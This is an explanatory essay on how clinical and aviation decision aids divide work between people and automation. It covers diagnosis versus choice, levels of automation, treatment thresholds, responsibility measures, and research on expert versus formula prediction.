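# Supporting diagnosis or recommending the choice: how decision aids divide work between people and automation

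## The two halves of a decision and the aids that support them

A decision aid is a tool, today usually software, that helps a person work out what is going on or choose what to do about it. Doctors use such aids to read heart tracings and set drug doses, pilots use them to spot converging traffic and steer clear of it, and naval crews use them to identify aircraft on radar and decide whether to fire. Psychologists who study this kind of work divide a decision into a front end (noticing the relevant information and assessing the situation) and a back end (choosing a course of action). An aid can take over part or all of either half. Designers therefore have to decide whether the aid should stop at an assessment and leave the choice to the person, or go on to recommend a choice and perhaps carry it out.

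### One patient, from symptoms to treatment

Suppose a 58-year-old man arrives in an emergency department after an hour of pressure in his chest. The doctor first looks for cues, information that helps identify the situation. She asks when the pain began and whether it spreads to his arm. She records an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and orders a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases.

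She forms a diagnosis from these cues. The chest pain could come from a heart attack, but also from a blood clot in the lung, a tear in the wall of the aorta or acid reflux. Troponin takes time to rise, so if she suspects a heart attack and the first result is normal, she repeats the test some hours later. Her diagnosis leads her to look for more cues, and she may repeat this cycle several times.

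Then the doctor has to choose what to do. She can send the patient straight to have a blocked artery reopened, admit him, watch him for some hours or let him go home. The likelihood of a heart attack matters, but she must also weigh the harm of missing one against the cost and risk of treating a man who has only reflux. Once she has chosen, she and other staff must act on the decision. She writes the order, a nurse gives the drugs, and ward staff find a bed.

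A computer could enter this sequence at any point. It could collect the tracing and the blood results on one screen and highlight the abnormal ones, leaving the doctor to interpret them. It could combine his age, symptoms, tracing and troponin into a single figure, such as an 18 per cent probability of a heart attack. Using an algorithm to combine several cues into one estimate or category is called automated integration. The computer could recommend admitting him, with or without showing the probability behind the recommendation. Or it could place the order itself. The screen and the probability are front-end support. The recommendation is back-end support, and a computer that places the order goes beyond supporting the choice to acting on it.

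### Where the terms come from

In a 2010 review of decision research in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Ute Fischer distinguished front-end judgement from back-end decision processes. Front-end judgement includes attending to cues, evaluating what they mean, and formulating a diagnosis or assessing the situation. Back-end processes include retrieving a course of action, weighing options, or mentally simulating a possible response. They also described two standards for judging how well a person does in either half. Correspondence is accuracy against the facts, such as whether a patient diagnosed with a blocked artery actually has one. Coherence is consistency, such as whether the diagnosis follows from the evidence the doctor had. A doctor can reason coherently to a diagnosis of heart attack and still be wrong because the patient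 has reflux.

*Decision Making in Human Performance*, a set of lecture slides, divides automated decision support "roughly" into front-end aids, which help with diagnosis and situation assessment, and back-end aids, which recommend a treatment or other course of action. It credits the distinction between the front and back ends of a decision to Mosier and Fischer. The slides appear to follow an earlier edition of *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance*, a textbook whose fifth edition is by Wickens, Helton and colleagues (2021).

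The same slides give the front end some arithmetic. A cue has a diagnosticity, *d*, which measures how much evidence it should offer for one hypothesis over another, and a reliability, *r*, which measures how far one can believe the cue itself. Both run from 0 to 1, and the information value of the cue is their product:

information value = *d* × *r*

Kidney disease can also raise troponin, which lowers the diagnosticity (*d*) of a raised result in a patient with the disease. A mix-up of blood samples lowers the reliability (*r*). A result with a diagnosticity of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.9 would have an information value of 0.72, the product of the two. A cue with a value of 1 would settle the diagnosis alone, but few cues come near that, so the doctor has to combine several. People tend to give cues roughly equal weight whatever their information value, and to give too much weight to the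 most conspicuous one. An aid that weights the cues properly could help with both faults.

The back end of a decision, choosing an action, also requires a value for each outcome. In the standard model of choice under uncertainty, the decision maker lists the possible states of the world and the available options, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and adds up the products for each option. The probabilities come from the front end, diagnosis, but people have to supply the values, and patients, doctors and hospital managers may disagree about them.

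### Four stages, each with its own levels

A finer division grew out of aviation. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, a talk on the history of the field, Wickens traces the research to accidents such as the Eastern Airlines crash in the Everglades, which he attributes to over-reliance on the autopilot, and to the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) failure in the 1990s to field an advanced automation system for air traffic control. A National Research Council panel studied the human side of automating controllers' work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave the scheme that emerged from this period its standard form in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They started from the premise that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so designers need a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how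 far.

They distinguished four stages. Information acquisition is gathering and registering data. Information analysis is drawing inferences from the data, including diagnosis and prediction. Decision selection is choosing an action, and action implementation is carrying it out. Acquisition and analysis make up the front end, and decision selection is the back end. Strictly speaking, action implementation lies beyond the decision, but Sebok and Wickens (2017), in *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction*, group it with decision selection, since both concern what to do rather than what is the case.

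The stage an aid supports does not determine how much of the work the machine does. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, distinguishes the type of automation, which is the part of human information processing it supports, from the level, which is how control is divided between person and machine. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale of levels in the late 1970s for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest of its ten levels, the computer gives no help. At the fourth it suggests one option, at the fifth it carries out that option if the person approves, and at the sixth it gives the person a limited time to veto the option before it acts. At the tenth it decides and acts without regard to the person. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected, and Sebok and Wickens hold that no particular number of levels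 is correct.

The patient with chest pain shows how a designer could set the level separately at each stage.

| Stage | Part of the decision | A lower level | A higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Front end | The screen lists every result as it arrives | The software hides results that it classes as irrelevant |
| Information analysis | Front end | The software plots the change in troponin | The software combines all the cues into one probability of a heart attack |
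| Decision selection | Back end | The software lists the options, from discharge to surgery | The software selects admission unless the doctor objects in time |
| Action implementation | Carrying out the choice | The software fills in an order for the doctor to sign | The software sends the order and reserves the bed |

The settings are not wholly independent. Sebok and Wickens observe that a machine at the highest level of decision selection has chosen to execute an action, so it must also have a high level of action implementation. Researchers often combine stage and level into one measure, the degree of automation, which rises when a machine reaches a later stage or has more authority at its current one. This measure is convenient, but it can hide the important difference between stage and level. For example, an experiment that compares a plain list of results with a program that places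 orders changes both, so its result cannot show which one had the effect.

In *Response to Kaber*, part of an exchange about the evidence for stage models, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The doctor who moves back and forth between tests and diagnosis is a small example of this problem. The scheme has still lasted as a way to sort machines by what they do.

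Medical researchers still divide decisions into stages when they review a field. When a patient enters or leaves hospital, staff carry out medication reconciliation by listing everything the patient takes, comparing the list with the drugs on order, and resolving any differences. In *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, Tabja Bortesi, Becerra and colleagues (2026) matched these three tasks to the stages of information acquisition, information analysis and decision selection, and found 94 studies that had applied machine learning to at least one of them. All of them dealt with listing the drugs, mostly by extracting names and doses from doctors' notes or recognising pills in photographs. Only two also detected differences between lists, and none addressed what to do about a difference. Nearly all the work was at an early stage, with 93 studies developing models on existing data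 and one testing how usable a tool was.

The count leaves out any later work with newer language models, because the search ended in June 2024, nearly two years before the review appeared. It also excludes tools that run purely on hand-written rules, and an earlier review of electronic reconciliation tools, which the same team cite, found that about half could detect discrepancies automatically. Assigning stages also required judgement. Two of the studies predicted which drugs a pharmacy's list had probably left out. Tabja Bortesi and colleagues treat this as part of compiling the list, and hence as acquisition, although guessing at a missing drug looks much like inference.

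### Two terms that cover both halves

In medicine, most of these aids are called clinical decision support systems, meaning software that gives a health professional information or advice about a particular patient. Such a system might estimate the patient's chance of a heart attack, warn of a penicillin allergy, or propose a dose of blood thinner. An online textbook does not qualify because it contains nothing about the particular patient. The term covers aids for both halves of a decision, so a finding that "decision support" works or fails is hard to interpret without knowing what the software did. For this reason, reviewers of medical trials have compared success rates by function.

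Automation bias is the tendency to follow an aid's output without enough checking, or to miss what the aid does not flag. A doctor makes the first error if the software recommends discharge and she sends a patient home without looking at an abnormal tracing. She makes the second if the software highlights abnormal results but leaves one out, and she overlooks it for that reason. Both errors can occur even when the aid makes no recommendation. A wrong probability can mislead a doctor too, and whether it does so less often than a wrong recommendation has to be tested by experiment.

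### Borderline cases

Some aids are hard to classify as front-end or back-end support. Suppose the hospital's software displays a reminder that nobody has prescribed aspirin for a patient. The reminder concerns a treatment, which suggests back-end support, but it depends on a diagnosis that calls for aspirin. If the doctor recorded a heart attack in the chart, she did the front end and the software supplies only the treatment. If the software inferred the heart attack from the troponin, it did both halves and shows her only the last step. In Sebok and Wickens's account, automation often decides based on its own diagnosis, but a physician can also enter an independent diagnosis and ask for a treatment. Because the words on the screen may be identical in both cases, a reader of a trial has to find out where the diagnosis came from.

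Reminders to order a test are hard to classify for a different reason. A reminder to order a second troponin suggests an action, which the doctor can accept or refuse as she would a suggested drug, so its form places it at the back end. But the purpose of the test is to obtain a cue, which is part of the front end.

An alarm, conversely, is an assessment that can work as an instruction to act. A bedside monitor that sounds when the heart loses its rhythm reports the patient's condition, but staff are trained to respond at once and don't stop to weigh alternatives. Airliners separate assessment from action more clearly. Their collision-avoidance equipment first alerts the crew to nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, instructs the pilot to climb or descend. An alarm also contains a choice, because its designer had to set the level at which it sounds, and a lower level catches more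 emergencies but causes more false alarms. Labels such as "high risk" likewise contain somebody's view of how much risk is too much. An estimate of 18 per cent instead leaves the doctor to compare it with her treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating. Sebok and Wickens similarly distinguish statistical software that reports an estimate with its margin of uncertainty from software that recommends accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

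A diagnosis may leave only one treatment worth considering. For example, some electrocardiograms point to a completely blocked coronary artery, and the usual response is to reopen it as fast as possible. An experienced doctor recalls what to do instead of comparing options. *Decision Making in Human Performance* calls this strategy direct retrieval and considers it reasonable when the situation is familiar and the diagnosis clear. The doctor does have to compare options if the patient has recently bled into the brain, because the treatment requires drugs that hinder clotting. Without such a complication, she has almost the same work left whether a program identifies the blocked artery or recommends reopening it. A trial that compared the two programs only on these patients could therefore provide little evidence about which half of a decision to automate.

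## The theoretical case for automating diagnosis more than choice, and the objections

When a diagnosis leaves several treatments open, software can stop there or recommend one. Human factors researchers have given three main reasons for stopping at the diagnosis, or at least for giving the software less authority over the choice. Choosing requires values that the software and its user may not share. A recommendation can go wrong at two steps, the diagnosis and the choice, instead of one. And a person who has not assessed the situation will have trouble noticing that a recommendation is wrong. All three reasons have some merit, but each supports a narrower conclusion than automating the diagnosis and leaving the choice entirely to the user.

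### Choice needs values as well as probabilities

Sebok and Wickens point out that a diagnosis usually has a ground truth. A hospital can eventually find out whether a patient had a heart attack. A treatment chosen under uncertainty has no such standard, because the choice also depends on values. A doctor and a program can assign the same probability to a heart attack and recommend different treatments without either being wrong.

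The treatment threshold puts this disagreement into numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let *benefit* be the amount by which treatment improves the outcome of a patient who has it, after subtracting side effects, and let *harm* be the amount by which treatment worsens the outcome of a patient who does not. On average, treating the patient changes the outcome by

*p* × benefit − (1 − *p*) × harm

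Treatment is worthwhile when this sum is above zero. At the threshold, which we can call *p\**, the two terms are equal, so *p\** × benefit = harm − *p\** × harm. Moving the terms in *p\** to one side gives *p\** × (harm + benefit) = harm, and therefore

*p\** = harm / (harm + benefit)

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, two American physicians, brought this calculation into medicine in 1975. The threshold for treating is low when the treatment is cheap and safe and the disease is dangerous, so a doctor should treat even when the disease is unlikely, but it is high when the treatment is risky and the disease is mild.

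Suppose two men arrive with chest pain, each with an 18 per cent probability of a heart attack, and the doctor is considering strong anti-clotting drugs. On an invented scale of health, the drugs add 22 points for either man if he is having a heart attack. Side effects subtract 2 points for the first man, whether or not he is having one. They subtract 10 for the second man, who had a bleeding stomach ulcer last month.

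| | Harm if no heart attack | Net benefit if heart attack | Threshold | Average effect of treating at 18 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 2 | 20 | 2 / 22 = 9 per cent | +2.0 points |
| Second man | 10 | 12 | 10 / 22 = 45 per cent | −6.0 points |

The doctor should treat the first man and not the second, although both have the same probability, 18 per cent. Suppose the software has a single built-in threshold and displays only "treat" or "do not treat". With a threshold of 15 per cent it recommends the drugs for both men, and with a threshold of 25 per cent for neither. No single threshold gives the right answer for both. If the software displays "18 per cent" instead, the doctor can apply a different threshold to each man. She can also see how close each man's probability is to the threshold. A bare "treat" from a program with a threshold of 15 per cent could mean a probability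 of 16 per cent or 95 per cent.

A better program would use information about the ulcer to calculate a separate threshold for each patient. That answers part of the argument, since the risk of bleeding is a fact about the patient that software can take into account. But two patients with the same ulcer may disagree about how bad a bleed is compared with damage to the heart. A program could let patients enter that preference too, or show its threshold beside the probability so that the doctor could substitute her own. The argument is therefore strongest against recommendations based on a fixed threshold that the user cannot see.

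A probability also helps only users who have a sensible threshold for acting on it. Many doctors have never worked one out, and a hospital might reasonably prefer a threshold agreed on by its heart specialists to one that a junior doctor improvises on a night shift. The recommendation would still reflect value judgments, but the hospital would have made them openly.

### A recommendation can go wrong at two steps

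Suppose a program diagnoses 90 per cent of patients correctly. Among those patients, it then picks the right treatment 90 per cent of the time. If a wrong diagnosis always leads to a wrong treatment, the program recommends the right treatment for

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

or 81 per cent of patients. The user of the diagnosis meets 10 errors in every 100 patients, and the user of the recommendation meets 19.

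The result depends on the assumptions. A wrong diagnosis sometimes leads to the right treatment, for instance when a doctor confuses two infections that respond to the same antibiotic. If this happens in three of every ten wrong diagnoses, the program's recommendations are right for 84 per cent of patients (0.81 + 0.1 × 0.3). The two kinds of error may also occur in the same patients. If each step fails for 10 per cent of patients, and both fail for the same difficult patients, both steps succeed for 90 per cent. If the failures never coincide, both succeed for only 80 per cent.

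A more basic problem with using this calculation against recommendations is that somebody has to choose the treatment anyway. If the program stops at the diagnosis and the doctor, relying on it, chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time, her patients also receive the right treatment 81 per cent of the time. If she chooses correctly only 80 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 72 per cent, and the program's recommendation would have served them better. The calculation does show that a recommendation is less reliable than the diagnosis it rests on. But whether the program should choose depends on whether it chooses better than the doctor, and the calculation doesn't compare the two.

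The lower figure still matters for trust. A doctor who has learned to trust the program's diagnoses may trust its recommendations just as much, though they are wrong nearly twice as often in this example. Sebok and Wickens add that she will count some sound recommendations as errors because her values differ from the program's, so the program will seem less reliable to her than it is by its own standard. When she disagrees with a recommendation to send a patient home, the cause could be either the program's low estimate of the risk of a heart attack or its high threshold for admission.

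### A person who has not assessed the situation is a poor check on the machine

Designers who let software recommend treatments usually keep a doctor in charge to catch its mistakes. To catch one, she needs to know enough about the patient to see that the advice does not fit. If she has examined the electrocardiogram and formed a view, she will notice that something is wrong when the software recommends discharging a man with a probable heart attack. A doctor who has read only the recommendation has nothing to compare it with, so to check it she has to examine the electrocardiogram and form a view herself.

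Sebok and Wickens call the general problem "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity" and trace it to three causes. People stop monitoring a machine that rarely fails, they remember less about a situation in which they have not acted, and over the years they lose the skill to step in. The FAA similarly warns in its design standard for automation that users cannot stay aware of a system passively, and that reducing their involvement may slow their response in an emergency.

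But this reasoning favours front-end support less clearly than its advocates suppose, because automating the diagnosis also relieves the doctor of assessing the patient. If the aim is to keep her familiar with the case, the obvious design is for her to make the diagnosis and the software to propose a treatment. This argument for automating diagnosis therefore works only if choosing a treatment keeps a doctor thinking about the patient's condition and approving a recommendation does not. That is plausible, because a doctor choosing between drugs must ask about ulcers and allergies, but it is a claim about behaviour that only experiments can settle.

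Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that models of this kind predict much. They report that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, human factors models were of little use in predicting how well operators performed. They rely on their own research, part of it unpublished when they wrote, and trained operators running an industrial process differ from a doctor reading a screen between patients. Still, their report is a reason to treat the mechanism as a hypothesis when applying it to skilled people at work.

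To address these concerns, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed that designers judge a form of automation first by its effects on the person (workload, awareness, complacency and skill), and then by its reliability and how much harm a wrong outcome would do. For air traffic control, they favoured high levels of automation in gathering and analysing information, provided that the equipment was reliable. They accepted high levels of automated decision selection only where the risk was low. In risky situations, they advised that the computer do no more than suggest a preferred option, roughly the fourth of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. If designers gave it more authority over a risky choice, they should have the controller carry out part of that choice, which would give her a last chance to review it.

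This advice is milder than a ban on recommendations, because it would let software suggest the anti-clotting drugs but not order them if the doctor says nothing. Limiting the software's authority addresses the worry about unchecked action, but it does little about hidden values, since a suggestion depends on a threshold just as an order does.

### Fitts's lists and the objections to dividing the work

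The idea of assigning each part of a task to people or machines, whichever does it better, predates these arguments. In 1951 a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts listed the strengths of each in a report on improving air navigation and traffic control in the United States. The group thought people surpassed the machines of the day at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. It thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly, computing and doing many things at once. Later writers named the approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

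The lists only partly support automating diagnosis more than choice. They assign computation to machines, which includes combining several cues with the right weights, and leave judgement, such as valuing the outcomes, to people. But diagnosis also involves perceiving patterns and reasoning from particulars to a general conclusion, and Fitts's group assigned both to people. The entry on patterns is also out of date, now that software reads electrocardiograms and X-rays. Any division of labour based on who is better today will need revising as people or machines improve.

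Nehemiah Jordan criticized the lists in 1963, arguing that people and machines are complementary and should not be compared. To compare them on a task, an engineer has to describe the task in terms that suit a machine. Once he can do that, he can generally build a machine that does the task better than a person, so such comparisons keep moving work away from people without establishing what people are for. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a critique on the website of the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, traces a similar bias to the origins of the field. It argues that Fitts's remedies of training, design and automation served partly to make people perform as reliably as the machines engineers compared them to.

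Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, objected to the substitution assumption, the idea that a machine can take over one piece of a job and leave the rest unchanged. They argued that automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. A doctor who receives a probability of a heart attack may order fewer tests, start checking whether a nurse typed in the right age, or spend her time explaining the figure to the patient. This undermines the error calculation above, which assumed that she would choose correctly 90 per cent of the time whatever the program did. Her accuracy may rise because she has more time, or fall because she has stopped looking at the tracing.

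Dekker and Woods would ask how to make people and automation get along, rather than who does what. That is a useful correction, but designers still have to decide what appears on the screen. A team that wants doctors and software to cooperate must choose whether to display a probability, a recommended drug or both, and must expect any of these to change how the doctors work.

A related objection is that the parts of a decision depend on each other too closely to be assigned separately. Suppose a further test would move the probability of a heart attack from 18 per cent to either 12 or 40 per cent. The test is useless for both of the men above, because either result leaves the first man above his treatment threshold of 9 per cent and the second below his threshold of 45. For a third man with a threshold of 25 per cent, the same test would decide the treatment. A diagnostic program therefore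 can't determine which cues are worth collecting without some information about the values that set the treatment threshold. Treatment can also provide new cues for diagnosis, as when a doctor gives a drug partly to see whether the patient responds.

This dependence makes the two halves of a decision harder to separate, but separating them can still be useful. A program can report its estimate after each test and leave the doctor to decide when to stop. However, automating "only the diagnosis" passes some decisions about the back end to the designer, including how much testing is enough.

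### When the diagnosis settles the choice

Leaving the choice to the doctor protects the patient only if the software's output leaves the doctor a real choice. Suppose the first man is having a heart attack, but the software wrongly reports a probability of 3 per cent. That is below his threshold, so a doctor who believes the figure will withhold anti-clotting drugs, just as she would if the software had wrongly recommended against treatment. A label can restrict her choice more than a number, because if the screen reads "acid reflux", she may never consider the drugs. Displaying a probability instead of a recommendation protects against hidden value judgments and helps when the estimate is near the threshold, but it does not protect against a badly wrong estimate.

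Advocates of front-end support can reply that a diagnosis is easier to check. The doctor can compare it with the tracing, and a second troponin test may expose the error within hours. This is an advantage if she makes the comparison and the patient has not yet gone home.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure how much a person contributes once an aid has given its output. They are concerned with causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual influence on the outcome, as distinct from the duties she has in her job or the blame a court might assign. Their measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. An even split between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit, and an action that is certain in advance has an entropy of 0. For a person who takes action *X* after an aid gives output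 *Y*, the human share is

Resp = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*) = [*H*(*X*, *Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*)

Here *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about what the person will do, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains given the aid's output. *H*(*X*, *Y*) is the uncertainty about the action and the output together. The share is 0 if the output determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of the output.

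Suppose an aid labels 50 of 100 patients "high risk" and the other 50 "low risk", and the doctor treats 45 of the first group and 5 of the second. She treats half the patients and the aid labels half of them high risk, so *H*(*X*) and *H*(*Y*) are both 1 bit. The four combinations of label and action have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, so their joint entropy is 1.47 bits. Her share is (1.47 − 1) / 1, or 47 per cent, although she departed from the label in only 10 cases. If she had departed from it once in each group, her share would have been 14 per cent.

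The measure captures whether the doctor made a difference, regardless of whether it was for the better. A doctor who examined all 100 patients carefully and agreed with every label would score 0, while one who overrode 10 labels at random, five in each group, would score 47 per cent.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets but leaves the decision to fire to a human operator, who has some independent information about each object. They calculated that the operator's share fell below 20 per cent when the machine was more than twice as sensitive as she was (sensitivity being how well each can tell targets from other objects), and was close to 0 when it was more than three times as sensitive. When the two were equally sensitive, her share was between 40 and 60 per cent if both were good at the task, and between 60 and 80 per cent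 if both were poor, because a poor aid gives her little reason to change her mind. Automating only the classification can therefore leave a person formally in charge of a decision to which she adds almost nothing.

The same model lends some support to the argument from values. Its user acts when the evidence is stronger than a criterion, which for an unaided person is

criterion = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (harm / benefit)

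where *p* is now how common targets are before anyone looks. This contains the same ratio of harm to benefit as the treatment threshold. For the two men with chest pain the ratios are 0.1 and 0.83, so a doctor should demand about eight times stronger evidence before treating the second. Douer and Meyer found that with a machine three times as sensitive as its operator, the human share was under 10 per cent when the two had similar criteria. It rose to between 40 and 50 per cent when the criteria differed more than tenfold. A rational user relies less on a more accurate machine if its classifications reflect values she does not hold, and so loses part of the benefit of its accuracy.

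These figures are for an ideal user who knows exactly how good the machine is, uses all her information well and is under no time pressure. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared them with real behaviour in two laboratory experiments where people sorted items into two categories with the help of aids of differing quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with both the share of responsibility participants actually had and the share they believed they had. However, participants who were poor at the task and had a much better aid relied on it too little, and so took on more responsibility than the ideal user would.

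## Studies of who should combine the evidence: expert or formula

Automating the front end makes sense only if software can combine cues at least as well as the person it relieves. Psychologists were testing this long before hospitals had computers. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl examined whether an expert or a formula makes better predictions from the same information about a person. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, defined clinical prediction as a judgement someone reaches by thinking the information over, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues, and mechanical prediction as one produced by an equation or another fixed procedure.

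"Clinical" predictions here include those made by loan officers and parole interviewers as well as doctors. The labels "clinical" and "mechanical" refer only to how the evidence is combined. If a doctor examines a heart tracing and types in what she sees, and an equation turns her entries into a probability, the prediction is mechanical.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe a typical comparison from Pennsylvania's parole board. An interviewer with access to each prisoner's file rated the risks of releasing him, and the board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of the released prisoners failed within a year, for instance by committing a crime or absconding. The interviewers' ratings did not predict these failures, and their highest correlation with any outcome was 0.06, where 0 means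 no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached 0.22, which is still a poor prediction. The interviewers could have consulted the same kind of background facts.

### How often the formula wins

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 such comparisons on human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. The rest, roughly half, were close to ties. A formula is therefore seldom much less accurate than an expert, but a hospital that adopts one has a fair chance of gaining no accuracy. Even then, the formula may be worth using if it frees the doctor for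 other work.

The average also covers very different tasks. In *Data in context*, a review of how factory operators interpret data, Müller, Kessler and colleagues (2021) note that the advantage of formulas varies with the type of prediction, the formula and the amount of information. They say people do clearly worse in noisy environments, where the regularities are too weak for a person to notice, and in highly predictable ones, where the rule is easy but attention occasionally lapses.

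*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) uses statistical decision theory to justify Meehl's result when there are few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and the researcher scores predictions only by their average performance.

A simple example shows why these conditions favour a formula. Suppose 100 patients have identical recorded cues and 30 of them are having a heart attack. A formula that predicts "no heart attack" for all of them is right 70 times. A doctor who knows the rate might instead pick out 30 patients by instinct. If her instinct adds no information, she will on average correctly classify 9 of the 30 patients having heart attacks (0.3 × 30) and 49 of the other 70 (0.7 × 70), or 58 in all. With only the recorded cues, she can do no better than make the same prediction every time, as the formula does.

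The example also shows why average accuracy is a weak standard. The formula is right for 70 of the 100 patients but detects no heart attacks, while a doctor whose treatment threshold is 9 per cent should treat all 100.

### Pathologists who measured and a formula that combined

Hillel Einhorn, an American psychologist, separated gathering cues from combining them in a 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients, all of whom later died. They rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant to the severity of the disease, then gave an overall severity rating. Einhorn developed formulas that predicted survival time from the nine ratings and validated them against the patients' actual survival times.

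The pathologists' overall ratings had almost no correlation with survival, and some correlations ran in the wrong direction. The formulas' predictions had a modest but statistically significant correlation with survival. The pathologists had therefore recorded useful information about each slide but lost it when they combined it into an overall rating. The formulas could not be applied until a pathologist had examined the slide.

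In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) concluded from results like this one that people are good at knowing what to look for and at coding it, but bad at combining information from diverse sources. He compared experts to chess grandmasters, who consider no more moves than weaker players do but know which moves deserve attention. In the four-stage model, this division of labour assigns information acquisition to the person and information analysis to the machine. Designers of cooperative aids later based rules on this division.

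Einhorn's comparison somewhat favored the formulas, because he fitted them to survival time while the pathologists were rating severity, which may not track survival closely. Measuring can also be hard to separate from combining. Dawes and colleagues ask whether an expert's overall impression of a slide is one more cue to enter into the formula or already combines the cues. Like Fitts's lists, this division of work between expert and formula reflects the machines of its time, since software can now code many features of an image itself.

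### Three cues with equal weights

Most of the formulas in this research are linear models, which multiply each cue by a weight and add up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃

Dawes called a model proper if a statistical method such as regression chooses the weights that best predict the outcome. In an improper model, the weights are set some other way, such as by making them all equal, following someone's intuition, or picking them at random.

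He used three cues to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate their psychology graduate students: entrance test score, undergraduate grade average and the selectivity of the student's college. Before adding such cues, one has to standardize each value by subtracting the cue's average and dividing by its standard deviation (the typical spread around the average). Suppose the averages among applicants are 650, 3.5 and 3, and the standard deviations are 50, 0.2 and 1. Two invented applicants then compare as follows, with standardized values in brackets.

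| | Test score | Grade average | College selectivity | Sum of standardized values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 750 (+2.0) | 3.3 (−1.0) | 3 (0.0) | +1.0 |
| Second applicant | 680 (+0.6) | 3.7 (+1.0) | 4 (+1.0) | +2.6 |

The second applicant ranks higher. If we added the raw numbers instead, the first would rank higher, by 756.3 to 687.7, because the test is marked in hundreds. Once the cues are on the same scale, the exact weights matter much less. Doubling the weight of the test score brings the sums to 3.0 and 3.2, so the second applicant still leads. The first moves ahead only when the test score has more than about 2.1 times the weight of each other cue.

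The same insensitivity appears in the mathematics. Suppose two cues, *X* and *Y*, are standardized and uncorrelated. One formula gives *Y* double weight (*X* + 2*Y*) and another gives *X* double weight (2*X* + *Y*). Their covariance is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, and each has a variance of 1² + 2² = 5, so the two formulas have a correlation of 4/5, or 0.80, even though they weight the cues in opposite order. But a formula fails if a weight has the wrong sign, so it needs experts who know that high grades predict a good outcome and high troponin predicts a bad one.

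Dawes compared several methods on the same data. The table below shows how each method's predictions correlated with the actual outcome. The "model of the judge" is a linear formula fitted to an expert's own past judgements. The regression figures come from cases that were not used to fit the weights.

| Prediction | Average judge | Model of the judge | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
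| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in all four comparisons. They also beat regression in three of them, because regression needs many cases to find good weights. Dawes put the requirement at 15 or 20 cases per cue. The Illinois data had only nine students per cue (90 students and ten cues). The personality test data had about 78 patients per cue (861 patients and 11 test scores), and there regression did much better than equal weights.

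A formula that imitates a judge predicts better than the judge. Dawes argued that the formula extracts the judge's general policy and applies it consistently, while the judge is swayed by the previous case or by irrelevant details. But formulas with random weights of the right sign did about as well as the imitations, so the benefit seems to come mainly from consistency.

The admissions committee's correlation of 0.19 in the last row rests on only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee kept changing its rating scale. It also leaves out rejected applicants, whom no one could follow up, and the resulting narrow range of ratings tends to lower the correlation. The formulas' correlations are low too. One dean rejected the comparison, saying "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that luck and later events shape a career so much that no method could predict it well.

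Dawes argued that correlation is a suitable measure because a university has a fixed number of places and needs only to rank its applicants. A doctor seeing a patient with chest pain, however, has to compare that patient's risk with a threshold. To convert a sum of +2.6 into a risk, someone must first find out how often past patients with that score had the disease. Equal weights can therefore rank patients without much data, but turning the ranking into the probabilities that front-end support should display requires records of outcomes.

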